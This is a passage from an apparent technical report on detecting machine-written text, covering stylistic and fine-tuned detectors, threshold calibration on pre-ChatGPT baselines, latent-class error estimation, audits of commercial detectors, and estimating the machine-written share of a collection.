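The method works fairly well on longer texts. Shan and colleagues used 14 features on five kinds of English text, including Wikipedia articles and Reddit answers. Their classifier was right 92% of the time on an equal mix of human text and text from eight openly available models. In separate tests, it was right 82% of the time for Gemini-3-Flash and 79% for GPT-5.4-mini. Word variety and entropy were the most dependable features, and both were higher in machine text.

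*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found the opposite for word variety in scientific writing, where human text tended to be more varied than text a model had revised. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) give averages for three collections of human and machine text, and whether the human or machine text is more varied also depends on the collection.

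| Average (human / machine) | PAN | COLING | Ghostbuster |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Type-token ratio | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.49 / 0.49 |
| Sentence-length variation | 14.7 / 8.6 | 8.9 / 7.9 | 7.6 / 6.1 |
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 64 / 43 | 78 / 72 | 82 / 70 |
| Pronouns | 12.4% / 8.4% | 7.4% / 7.1% | 8.5% / 6.6% |

In all three collections, machine text was harder to read than human text and its sentences varied less in length. But the gap in sentence-length variation was six times as large in PAN, which includes a lot of fiction, as in COLING, which draws on sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit. A classifier trained on PAN would give sentence-length variation too much weight when applied to COLING, and its weight for word variety could have the wrong sign.

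Polishing a human text leaves different traces from generating one in full. Shan and colleagues had three models edit human texts and found that the edited versions had only slightly more word variety than the originals, and lower entropy. Their features separated human text from fully generated text with an AUC of 0.97, but from edited text with only 0.80. So a stylistic classifier might well classify the honest customer's polished kettle review as human, even if the model had rewritten most of the sentences.

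### Fine-tuned transformers

A detector can instead learn its own features. Developers start with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, that has already been trained on large amounts of text, and train it further on labelled texts. The network splits each text into tokens, often up to a limit of 512, and turns each token into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding tokens. It then combines these lists into one for the whole text, and a final layer converts that list into a probability that the text is machine-written.

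During training, the penalty for each text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. If the network gives a machine-written post a 0.2 probability of being machine-written, the penalty is 1.61. At 0.8, the penalty is 0.22. The training program repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average penalty. This is called fine-tuning because the network has already been trained on language.

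A transformer can use word order and whole phrases, which the five features in the kettle example ignore. It can learn, for example, that chatbots often write phrases of the form "perfect for X and Y alike", such as "perfect for busy mornings and relaxing evenings alike". EditLens, which scored the LinkedIn posts in the first section, is a transformer-based detector. In Shan and colleagues' test, it separated human from AI-edited text with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.80 for the stylistic features. The comparison may favour EditLens somewhat, because the editing prompts came from its developers. Transformers may also cope better with short texts. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) cut essays of about 300 words to 50, and a detector based on the transformer RoBERTa lost the least accuracy, although it was still weak at that length.

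The drawback is that a detector can reduce the penalty by using any difference between the two halves of the training set. If the human half consists of tweets from 2016 and the machine half was generated in 2026, the names of politicians may be enough to tell them apart. If the human posts are about football and the machine posts are about kettles, the detector may learn to recognise the topic instead of machine-written text.

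Such shortcuts are hard to see inside a transformer, but Pudasaini and colleagues could check for them in a classifier that uses stylistic features, and they found one. The most influential feature of their COLING classifier was the number of paragraphs. Among the texts it classified correctly, the median was one paragraph for machine texts and 17 for human texts, a difference that reflects how the collection was formatted. Although the classifier had an F1 score of 80 out of 100, it flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts (74%) in a sample of 10,000 as machine-written.

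The classifiers also did much worse on collections they were not trained on. Those trained on PAN had F1 scores of 95 to 97 on PAN and 67 to 77 on COLING. Combining four classifiers raised the average F1 score on the Ghostbuster collection from 64, for the best PAN-trained classifier alone, to 95.

*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that fine-tuned detectors mostly amplify a signal that existed before fine-tuning, the predictability of the text. If so, they are prone, like training-free detectors, to flagging polished human prose, which is also predictable. With thresholds meant to flag 5% of human texts, the strongest public detectors flagged 71% to 98% of formal human essays. Agreement between a trained detector and Binoculars therefore shouldn't count as two independent pieces of evidence.

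### Researchers who write the machine half themselves

Fine-tuning needs thousands of labelled texts, and platforms rarely have any confirmed machine-written posts. The usual substitute is to collect human posts and ask language models to write counterparts. Khairallah and Zubiaga (2025) did this in *ALHD* for Arabic news, social media posts and reviews. They gave each human text to three models and asked for a new text on the same topic, in the same dialect and of similar length. The labels on the machine-written texts are certain, and matching the topic and length removes two of the obvious shortcuts that a classifier could use. Transformers fine-tuned on this dataset were often more than 90% accurate, but did worse on a kind of text they had not trained on.

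Researchers who train a classifier on text they generated themselves assume, though their papers seldom say so, that real offenders prompt models the same way. Someone who sells fake reviews might ask for thirty short complaints from tired parents, with typos, then keep the ten that sound best and change a few words. He might also fine-tune a model on real reviews, which can remove many of the stylistic differences between its output and human writing. A detector that catches 95% of the researchers' generated text could catch a much smaller share of his reviews, and nobody can measure the difference without a sample of them.

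In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) tested how much a detector's accuracy depends on the model, prompting method and type of text used to train it. They had seven models write abstracts, news, reviews and answers using six prompting methods, which ranged from supplying only details such as a title and length to having the model criticise and revise its own draft. They removed giveaways such as "Certainly!" and bullet points, then trained a separate detector on each combination. The detectors were nearly perfect on the combination used in training, but their accuracy dropped substantially under other conditions. Changes in pronouns, verb tenses and other features explained some of the drops, but no single feature explained all of them.

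New generators cause similar problems. Pudasaini and colleagues' best PAN classifier missed 23% of texts from GPT-5.2 and 0.4% of those from Gemini 3 Pro. Their best COLING classifier missed 3% of the GPT-5.2 texts and 18% of the Gemini 3 Pro texts. It also flagged 74% of human texts, which makes the 3% less impressive.

### MultiSocial

In *MultiSocial*, Macko, Kopal and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to social media. Their collection has 472,097 texts in 22 languages from Telegram, Twitter, Gab, Discord and WhatsApp. About 58,000 are human posts from earlier collections, and seven language models produced the rest, each by paraphrasing the human posts three times.

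The seven transformers that Macko and colleagues fine-tuned on this material had AUCs of 0.95 to 0.98. Five training-free detectors, including Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.75. Five detectors that other developers had trained on different data had AUCs of 0.35 to 0.76, and three of them did worse than guessing. So fine-tuning can work on short, informal posts, but these transformers had the large advantage of training on posts from the same platforms as the test posts, paraphrased in the same way and, with one exception, by the same models.

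Macko and colleagues also trained detectors on one platform and tested them on the others, using English and Spanish posts. They trained further detectors on all five platforms, with the same total amount of text as each single-platform detector. The table gives some of the average AUCs.

| Trained on | Discord | Gab | Telegram | Twitter | WhatsApp |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Discord | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
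| Telegram | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All five | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Telegram was the best single platform to train on, perhaps because its posts vary more in length and form. Discord posts were the easiest to classify, which is odd because they were also the shortest, with a median of nine words, and short texts should be harder. The paraphrasing may explain this. A model that has to rewrite "lol same" three times will probably add something, and the result may no longer look like chat. Casual replies that a bot operator had a model write from scratch would not contain these additions.

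Results varied more across languages. Detectors trained on English Telegram posts had an average AUC of 0.96 on English and 0.73 on Chinese. When the same amount of training text was split between English, Spanish and Russian, the average on Chinese rose to 0.86.

The fine-tuned detectors did slightly worse on text from Gemini, which Macko and colleagues had left out of training, and on text from two models that wrote shorter posts. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT could do better than the fine-tuned detectors when both the kind of text and the generator were new, as with news articles from other models.

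### Earlier work on Twitter

TweepFake, a dataset that Fagni and colleagues published in 2021, avoided the problem of artificial prompts by using real tweets from bots that imitated particular people. It has about 12,000 human and 12,000 machine tweets, all in English. Its six generators are long out of date, and the approach can cover only bots that researchers have already identified.

In *Stylometric Detection of AI-Generated Text in Twitter Timelines*, Kumarage and colleagues (2023) tried to identify when a credible account that someone has taken over starts posting machine-written tweets. Single tweets are too short to classify reliably, so the method tracks stylistic features along the timeline and looks for a lasting change.

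Suppose an investigator applies a simple version of change-point detection to eight successive posts whose average word lengths are 3.9, 4.1, 3.8, 4.2, 5.1, 5.3, 4.9 and 5.1 letters. The squared distances from the overall average of 4.55 add up to 2.60. If the investigator splits the series after the fourth post and uses a separate average for each part, 4.0 and 5.1, the total falls to 0.18. Almost any split reduces the total a little, so the investigator accepts one only if the reduction is large enough. The evidence for a change is stronger if several features change at the same point.

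Comparing an account's newer posts with its earlier ones requires no labelled machine text from that account. But a change may have an innocent cause, such as a company hiring a new social media manager or the owner starting to use a writing aid.

### Detection from a handful of examples

Few-shot detectors need only a few examples of the text they are meant to find. In *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations*, Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on Reddit comments by five million people to turn a group of posts into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents writing style. Training moved the embeddings of comments that one person had written at different times closer together, and those of different people farther apart. To find a generator's text, the detector compares the embedding of a few known examples with that of new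 posts, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction.

Accuracy here is the AUC over only those thresholds that flag at most 1% of human texts, rescaled so that 0.5 still means random guessing. A version that also learned from Twitter and StackExchange reached 0.89 with five examples and 0.97 with ten. Each item it classified was also a group of five or ten texts by one author, with up to 128 tokens per text, so the method suits accounts with several posts better than single messages.

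*Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2026) describes a way to learn a style embedding without needing to know who wrote the training posts. A language model paraphrases a human post, and a second model tries to reconstruct the post from its paraphrase, an embedding of its meaning and an embedding of its style. The network that produces the meaning embedding stays fixed during training, so the style embedding has to supply what the paraphrase changed, such as punctuation and word choice.

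On the same restricted measure, the LUSR detector scored 0.96 with five examples, compared with 0.89 for the best earlier style embedding. With one example it scored 0.69, the same as Binoculars with none. It scored 0.93 when used to detect several generators at once, with five examples of each. It also stayed above 0.90 when a program had paraphrased most of the machine texts, if the examples included paraphrased text.

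Another version of LUSR needs no examples from the generator whose text it is meant to detect. Its developers call it zero-shot, but this report counts it as a trained detector because it was fitted to about 319,000 labelled texts. On text from models absent from its training set, it had an ordinary AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.93 for a standard fine-tuned transformer. On unfamiliar kinds of writing, the transformer did better, with 0.95 compared with 0.91 for LUSR.

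Training on style does not always help. In the STEB benchmark, a general-purpose transformer called DeBERTa scored 36 out of 100 on standard AI-text detection, while the best style embedding scored 30. DeBERTa's original training included spotting words that another model had swapped into a text, which is a form of machine-text detection.

The few examples must come from the same generator as the text being sought, and preferably be the same kind of text. If an investigator produces them with a chatbot, the method again depends on the premise about prompts. Real examples sometimes turn up by accident, as when a bot posts a chatbot's refusal message. The account's other posts could then serve as examples for finding similar accounts, but someone would first have to check that the account is a bot, since people post such messages too.

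## Setting a threshold and measuring errors without labels

When the target is rare, even a small false-positive rate can mean that many of the flagged items are false positives. Suppose a site has 10,000 accounts, 1% of them are bots, and a detector catches 90% of the bots.

| False-positive rate | Bots flagged | Human accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 90 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 90/585 = 15% |
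| 1% | 90 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 90/189 = 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 of 100 | about 10 of 9,900 | 90/100 = 90% |

In general, with base rate $b$, true-positive rate $t$ and false-positive rate $f$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,t}{b\,t + (1-b)\,f}$$

The AUC hides this problem because it compares one random bot with one random human, which ignores the base rate. It also averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag far too many people. If the scores of bots and humans follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 90% of bots at a 5% false-positive rate has an AUC of 0.98. One that catches 90% at a 1% false-positive rate has an AUC of 0.995. The two AUCs are almost the same, but the second detector's precision is three times as high.

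So the investigator needs to know the false-positive rate to within a fraction of a percentage point. This rate is easier to measure than the false-negative rate because it requires only human-written text.

### Thresholds from old human text

A dated baseline is a collection of text that investigators treat as human-written because it predates ChatGPT's release. They score this text with the detector, then set the threshold so that the detector flags only the share they are willing to flag by mistake. Researchers have done this with web pages, social media posts and malicious emails.

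A detector's default threshold is a poor substitute for one set on a sample of human text. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to an editing company between 2018 and 2022. They converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and used 0.5 as the cut-off for every detector. False-positive rates ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for log-rank, mostly because 0.5 means different things for different detectors. In the Kazakh study, *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, one widely downloaded detector flagged 81.4% of human passages at its default setting. Training-free detectors with thresholds set to flag 1% of a sample of Kazakh human text flagged 0.6% to 1.4% of new human passages.

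The old text should come from the same site as the text under investigation. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) scored 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026. It set its main detector's English threshold to flag 1% of the human texts in a benchmark. On web pages from 2019 to 2021, the detector flagged 4.5% of those in English only and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language.

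To check whether some of these pages really were early machine text, Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4, a commercial detector, on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged only two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that the main detector had flagged. The main detector's false positives also clustered on particular websites, so it may have been reacting to page templates.

The baseline should also use the same unit as the decision, so a decision about accounts needs a baseline of accounts, not posts. Suppose an investigator sets a threshold that 1% of human-written posts exceed, and flags any account with at least one post above it. If the errors were independent, a person who wrote 20 posts without AI would have a 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, chance of being flagged. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports a similar rise from combining each applicant's essays. To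 measure the false-positive rate for accounts, the investigator can apply the whole rule to old accounts and count how many it flags.

### Conformal calibration and the rule of three

Conformal calibration gives a guarantee about the false-positive rate without assuming anything about the shape of the scores. Suppose an investigator has scored 999 old human posts, and seven of them score at least as high as a new post. The new post's conformal p-value is

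$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of old posts scoring at least as high}}{1 + \text{number of old posts}} = \frac{8}{1000} = 0.008$$

If a person wrote the new post, and people write as they did before, the post is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten. An investigator who flags posts with p-values of 0.01 or less will flag at most 1% of human posts on average.

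The guarantee requires old and new human posts to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their dates would make no statistical difference. If people wrote every post on a site, about 1% of the posts would still have p-values of 0.01 or less. A p-value of 0.008 therefore does not mean there is a 0.8% chance that a person wrote the post.

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, applied conformal calibration to seven detectors, using 5,000 human texts from each of four collections. Scores depended strongly on length, so they set a separate threshold for each range of lengths. Stricter limits on false positives still reduced detection. On one collection, Binoculars caught 83% of machine texts with a limit of 20% and 63% with a limit of 0.5%. Zhu and colleagues drew their calibration and test texts from the same collections, which made the human texts exchangeable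 by design. A platform that calibrates on posts from 2021 and examines posts from 2026 cannot assume that its human texts are exchangeable.

The number of old texts also limits how low a false-positive rate an investigator can claim. If a detector's false-positive rate is $r$, the chance that it flags none of $N$ independent human texts is $(1-r)^N$. This chance falls to 5% when $r$ is about $3/N$. So if the detector flags none of the $N$ texts, the investigator can be 95% confident that $r$ is below about $3/N$.

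Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three commercial detectors, in the versions available in June 2026, on 495 passages that well-known authors had written before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, which puts their false-positive rates below about 0.6%. With 1% bots and a 90% true-positive rate, a false-positive rate of 0.6% would give a precision of 60%, so a detector that flagged none of the 495 passages could still be wrong in 40% of the cases it flags. The passages were not fully independent, because each of the 99 authors contributed five. In the worst case, where an author's passages all get the same result, the upper limit on the false-positive rate is 3/99, or 3%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, an investigator would need about 3,000 independent human-written texts without a false alarm.

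### How a baseline goes out of date

A detector's false-positive rate can change as people's writing changes. Park and colleagues isolated the effect of style by comparing manuscripts before and after a human editor revised them. Editing raised the false-positive rate of Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered that of MAGE, a trained detector, from 16.7% to 7.6%. Changes of topic can have similar effects. A scoring model from 2023 will assign a low probability to the name of a product launched in 2026, which makes both human and machine posts about it look more human.

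People may also pick up words and phrases from the chatbots they read, which would make their own writing look more like machine text. Park and colleagues found that editing changed the scores less in manuscripts from 2023 to 2025, and suggest that recent writing has become more like the detectors' training text. But editing would also change the scores less if some authors had run their drafts through a chatbot before sending them to the editor.

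*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) has the same difficulty. Pangram flagged none of the paper's academic texts from 2013 to 2015, but 15% of those from 2023 to 2025. The recent rate ranged from 2.1% in chemistry to 26.6% in theology. Undisclosed AI use probably explains much of the rise, but we can't tell how much from the scores alone. We also can't tell whether theologians use AI more than chemists or just write in a way that looks more like AI text.

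The study also found that Pangram flagged 64% of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015 after a language model had lightly edited them. If most of the author's wording survives such an edit, the text is not machine-written, and flagging it is a false positive. Millions of people now polish their writing this way, but no dated baseline can include this type of false positive, because nobody used language models like this in 2015.

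Drift matters most when a detector flags only a small share of text. The detector in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had a measured false-positive rate of 1.70% on human text from Reddit. The share of Reddit comments it flagged rose from 1.31% in early 2022 to 2.45% in 2024. A modest change in how people write could explain that rise of about one percentage point, but it could not explain the rise from 1.77% to 37.03% on the blogging site Medium.

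An investigator can measure ordinary drift by setting a threshold on posts from 2018 and testing it on posts from 2021. Changes since ChatGPT are harder to measure, so Visokay and colleagues had to assume how large they might be. In their statistical model, each false-positive rate can shift once after 2021. A shift of one standard deviation would change a rate of 4.5% to 2.8% or 7.2%.

None of this helps measure how much machine-written text a detector misses. Visokay and colleagues took their true-positive rates from benchmarks, and the rates varied widely between them. Binoculars caught 36% of the English text involving AI in one benchmark and 73% in another.

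### Estimating errors from the agreement of several detectors

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when every available test for a disease is unreliable. In 1980, the statisticians Hui and Walter showed that applying two imperfect tests to two populations can be enough to estimate both kinds of error. Their method is a latent-class model, which treats the true label of each item as a hidden variable. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (Slote and Lee, 2024) adapts it to machine-learning classifiers.

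Suppose detectors A and B have true-positive rates $t_A$ and $t_B$ and false-positive rates $f_A$ and $f_B$. If their errors are independent, the share of texts that both flag is

$$b\,t_A t_B + (1-b)\,f_A f_B$$

There are similar equations for the share that only A flags and the share that only B flags. The share that neither flags adds no information, because the four shares sum to 1. One collection therefore gives three equations for five unknowns (the four error rates and the base rate). A second collection adds three equations but only one unknown, its own base rate, so the two collections together give six equations for six unknowns.

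The following invented results come from two review sites.

| Reviews flagged by | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both detectors | 5.69% | 22.46% |
| A only | 6.81% | 12.54% |
| B only | 3.11% | 6.74% |
| Neither | 84.39% | 58.26% |

Detector A flags 12.5% of reviews on site 1 and 35.0% on site 2, a gap of 0.225. Detector B flags 8.8% and 29.2%, a gap of 0.204. Both detectors flag the same review 5.69% of the time on site 1 and 22.46% on site 2, which is more often than if their flags were independent. The excess is 0.0569 − 0.125 × 0.088 = 0.0459 on site 1 and 0.2246 − 0.350 × 0.292 = 0.1224 on site 2.

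With independent errors, the excess on each site equals $b(1-b)(t_A-f_A)(t_B-f_B)$, and the gaps equal $(b_2-b_1)(t_A-f_A)$ and $(b_2-b_1)(t_B-f_B)$. Dividing each excess by the product of the two gaps, 0.0459, removes the error rates:

$$\frac{b_1(1-b_1)}{(b_2-b_1)^2} = 1.00, \qquad \frac{b_2(1-b_2)}{(b_2-b_1)^2} = 2.67$$

The solution is a base rate of 10% on site 1 and 40% on site 2. The equations also allow 90% and 60%, with human and machine swapped, but an investigator can reject this by assuming the detectors are better than guessing. For detector A, $t_A - f_A$ is 0.225/0.3 = 0.75. Since A flags 12.5% of reviews on site 1, its false-positive rate is 0.125 − 0.10 × 0.75 = 5%, and its true-positive rate is 80%. The same steps give 2% and 70% for B.

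*Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies*, a veterinary study, sets out three conditions for the method. The populations must have different base rates, each test must have the same error rates in both populations, and the tests' errors must be independent of each other given the true status.

Equal error rates are hard to achieve, as the results on English and bilingual pages show. An investigator with only one collection has to split it. Slote and Lee do this with a clustering method, and *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) uses groups with different scores. With text detectors, grouping by score could put the most predictable human texts in one group, which would raise that group's false-positive rate.

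The independence assumption is even harder to meet. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, warn that medical tests that rely on the same mechanism are unlikely to be independent. Log-likelihood and Fast-DetectGPT both use a scoring model's word probabilities, so both may flag a predictable human text and miss an unusual machine-written one. Luo and colleagues found a common factor behind most of the variation in a group of detectors' scores, which suggests that such overlap is the norm.

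The next table shows how overlapping errors affect the review example. In the middle column, A also flags three quarters of the human-written reviews that B flags by mistake. In the last column, the investigator has unknowingly used two copies of detector A.

| | True value | Estimate with shared false positives | Estimate with two copies of A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base rate, site 1 | 10% | 12.4% | 12.5% |
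| Base rate, site 2 | 40% | 41.6% | 35.0% |
| A's false-positive rate | 5% | 2.9% | 0% |
| A's true-positive rate | 80% | 80% | 100% |

Shared false positives also lower the estimate of B's false-positive rate from 2% to 0.1%. Two copies of the same detector always agree, so the method estimates both error rates as zero.

The investigator would get no warning of this, because six equations with six unknowns can fit the data exactly even when the errors overlap. More detectors allow some checks, but these can be unreliable, although Slote and Lee say that independence is easy to test. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four tests, two of which tended to miss the same cases. Standard checks identified the right pair only 10% to 12% of the time, and wrongly flagged a pair of independent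 tests 50% to 65% of the time. Assuming independence typically overstated the true-positive rates of the two overlapping tests by about 9 percentage points, and sometimes by as much as 40.

Detectors of different types may have more independent errors. On 1.77 million old web pages, Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars and their main detector, a trained one, flagged 5,278 pages in common, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. This is weak evidence against the argument in *Amplifying, Not Learning* that both types rely on predictability, because Binoculars worked so poorly on these pages that its true-positive rate, as estimated by the fitted model, was almost the same as its false-positive rate. A detector that flags pages almost at random will have independent errors, but it is also of little use in the Hui-Walter equations because $t_B - f_B$ is close to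 zero.

The two detectors' misses had a correlation of 0.27 on a large benchmark. The correlation was 0.43 between the main detector and Pangram 4, which come from the same developer.

A dated baseline makes the latent-class method more reliable because the old text shows each detector's false-positive rate and how often both detectors flag the same human text. The investigator then no longer has to assume that false positives are independent. A single collection of new text gives three equations, enough to solve for the three remaining unknowns: the base rate and the two true-positive rates. The method still assumes that the detectors' misses are independent. If the detectors tend to miss the same machine text, the method will overstate their true-positive rates and understate how much machine text there is.

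### Self-revealing posts, hand checks and planted texts

Investigators can sometimes get a few labels indirectly, but each method measures only one kind of error, and usually on an unrepresentative group of texts.

Some posts contain evidence that a machine wrote them, such as a chatbot's refusal message. An investigator can remove the telltale phrase from these posts and count how many the detector misses. The miss rate is probably lower than for machine-written posts in general, because operators who post refusals by accident are careless, and more careful ones may edit their text or use better prompts. The investigator also needs to check that each post is machine-written, since people sometimes quote chatbots.

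Checking the highest-scoring items by hand can measure precision among those items, if reviewers can recognise what they are looking for. It doesn't measure how much the detector missed, and it overestimates precision for the whole set of flagged items, since those just above the threshold are more likely to be mistakes. A random sample of all flagged items avoids this bias. But reviewers often can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text, as Yang and Menczer found with their 250 highest-scoring accounts, and knowing that a detector flagged an item may influence their judgement.

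An investigator can measure the true-positive rate with planted texts, which are generated and mixed with real ones, but the result applies only to the models and prompts used. Epoch AI had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write 297 passages from short, plain prompts, and the commercial detectors missed between 0% and 1% of them. When the same models were given five passages by an author and imitated the style, the detectors missed 10% to 18%. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages in which Gemini imitated an author.

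Planted texts also give misleading results if they resemble the detector's training data. Visokay and colleagues estimated that their main detector caught 90% of fully machine-written English texts across several benchmarks. The estimate fell to 73% when they left out the benchmark whose training portion the developers had used to build the detector.

### Audits of commercial detectors

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) audited three commercial detectors and an open RoBERTa-based detector that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2 text. They collected 1,992 human texts from before 2020, including reviews, blogs, news articles and novels, and had four models write counterparts. They set each detector's threshold to keep its false-positive rate under a fixed cap and measured how much machine text it missed. The ranges in the table cover the four models.

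| Detector | Missed at a 0.5% cap | Missed at a 1% cap |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.35% | 0.05–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% |

GPTZero's drop from 100% to almost nothing probably comes from its coarse scores. It flagged the same 0.7% of human texts at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so those texts must have scored at least 0.9. To flag fewer than 0.5% of human texts, Jabarian and Imas had to raise the threshold so far that GPTZero flagged nothing.

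The results make all the detectors look somewhat better than they are, because Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds on the same texts they used to measure the misses. A 0.5% cap on false positives allows only about ten among 1,992 texts, so a few unusual texts could change the figures.

The detectors did less well on texts of under 50 words. For these texts, the false-positive rates did not stay below a fixed cap.

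| Texts under 50 words | Pangram: human texts flagged | Pangram: machine texts missed | GPTZero: human texts flagged | GPTZero: machine texts missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon reviews | 1.9% | 0–1.5% | 3.0% | 1.5–13% |
| Restaurant reviews | 2.5% | 0–6.7% | 3.3% | 6.7–20% |
| Blog posts | 0% | 0–3.4% | 1.7% | 0–14% |

These figures are less certain because there were only about 160 short human texts in total. If 1% of short restaurant reviews were machine-written, a detector that caught all of them and flagged 2.5% of human reviews would have a precision of 29%.

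Some of the short machine texts may also have been unusually easy to detect. In one of the examples that Jabarian and Imas print, the machine-written sample is Claude Sonnet 4's refusal to write a joke, which someone selling fake reviews would not deliberately post.

In newer tests, the best commercial detectors rarely flagged old human text. Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 old web pages, a false-positive rate of 0.01%. In Epoch AI's test, Originality.ai was the exception. It flagged 19 of the 495 human passages, and 16 of those 19 were fiction. Pangram 4 was weaker at catching machine text in languages other than English, and missed 29% of it in Visokay and colleagues' multilingual benchmark.

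*Commercial AI Text Detectors Lack Robustness for High-Stakes Environments* (2026), from FICS Research at the University of Florida, is much harsher than the other audits. It concludes that the tools are too unreliable to decide individual cases, because a simple change to the language model made them almost useless. This conflicts with the other audits less than it seems to, because the detectors do well when somebody posts the output of a plain prompt and worse when somebody changes the model or the prompt to avoid sounding like a chatbot. The newer figures don't establish how well the detectors work on short posts, because Epoch AI's passages were about 500 words long and Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters.

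## Estimating the machine-written share of a collection

An investigator can estimate what share of a collection is machine-written without identifying the machine-written texts. In the first section's example, a detector flagged 1,250 of 10,000 reviews, including 450 that people had written. Nobody could pick out those 450 from their scores. But if the investigator knows that the detector flags 80% of machine-written reviews and 5% of human-written ones, only a mix of 1,000 machine-written and 9,000 human-written reviews would produce 1,250 flags.

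If $F$ is the flagged share, $b$ the machine-written share, $t$ the true-positive rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$F = b\,t + (1-b)\,f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b = \frac{F-f}{t-f}$$

For the reviews, this gives (12.5 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 10%, which is the true share. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction can work even with a very poor detector. Suppose a site has 100,000 reviews, 10% of them machine-written, and a detector flags 30% of the machine-written reviews and 20% of the human-written ones. Only 3,000 of its 21,000 flags would be right, so the detector would be useless for judging individual reviews. The formula would still estimate the machine-written share at 10%, with a margin of about 2.5 percentage points for chance variation. But if the false-positive rate were really 21% instead of 20%, the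 same 21,000 flags would be consistent with no machine-written reviews. A larger collection would not fix this error, because it reduces only chance variation.

Visokay and colleagues built this kind of correction into their model of web pages. They estimate that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

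### Estimating the share from word frequencies

The machine-written share can also be estimated from the frequency of a single word, without a detector. Suppose "seamless" appears in 2% of human-written reviews, 12% of machine-written ones and 3.5% of new reviews. The machine-written share of the new reviews is then (3.5 − 2) / (12 − 2) = 15%. In a collection of 10,000 such reviews, 180 of the 1,500 machine-written reviews and 170 of the 8,500 human-written ones would contain the word. An investigator could therefore estimate the share from the number of reviews containing "seamless", even though each of those reviews is about equally likely to come from a person or a model.

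One word is a fragile basis for an estimate, since a company might launch a "seamless" kettle. Researchers therefore use many words and treat the collection as a mixture of human and machine text. They look for the share $b$ that makes the observed documents most probable, which means maximising the log-likelihood:

$$\log L(b) = \sum_i \log\left[(1-b)\,P(x_i) + b\,Q(x_i)\right]$$

Here $P(x_i)$ is the probability that a human-written document contains exactly the same listed words as document $i$, and $Q(x_i)$ is that probability for a machine-written document. Suppose the list has two words, "seamless" and "broken". "Seamless" appears in 2% of human-written reviews and 12% of machine-written ones, and "broken" appears in 10% and 4%. For a review that contains only "seamless", $P$ is 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018 and $Q$ is 0.12 × 0.96, or about 0.115. The table compares the observed counts with those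 expected for three possible shares.

| Review contains | Observed | Expected if 0% | Expected if 15% | Expected if 30% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Only "seamless" | 326 | 180 | 326 | 472 |
| Only "broken" | 886 | 980 | 886 | 792 |
| Both | 24 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
| Neither | 8,764 | 8,820 | 8,764 | 8,708 |
| Log-likelihood | | −4,617 | −4,564 | −4,596 |

The log-likelihood is highest at 15%. With hundreds of real words, no share fits every count exactly, so the method picks the share that makes the observed counts most likely. Multiplying the word probabilities assumes that words occur independently, which isn't true, so researchers need to test the method on mixtures of known composition.

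Liang, Izzo and colleagues developed this method to study peer reviews at AI conferences (*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, 2024). They took the human word frequencies from reviews written before ChatGPT, and the machine frequencies from reviews that a language model wrote when given the papers and the reviewers' instructions. They counted only adjectives, which gave the most stable results, and treated each sentence as a separate document. For the ICLR conference, the estimated share of machine-written sentences rose from 1.6% before ChatGPT to 10.6% in the 2024 reviews. Reviews for the *Nature* family of journals showed no significant rise.

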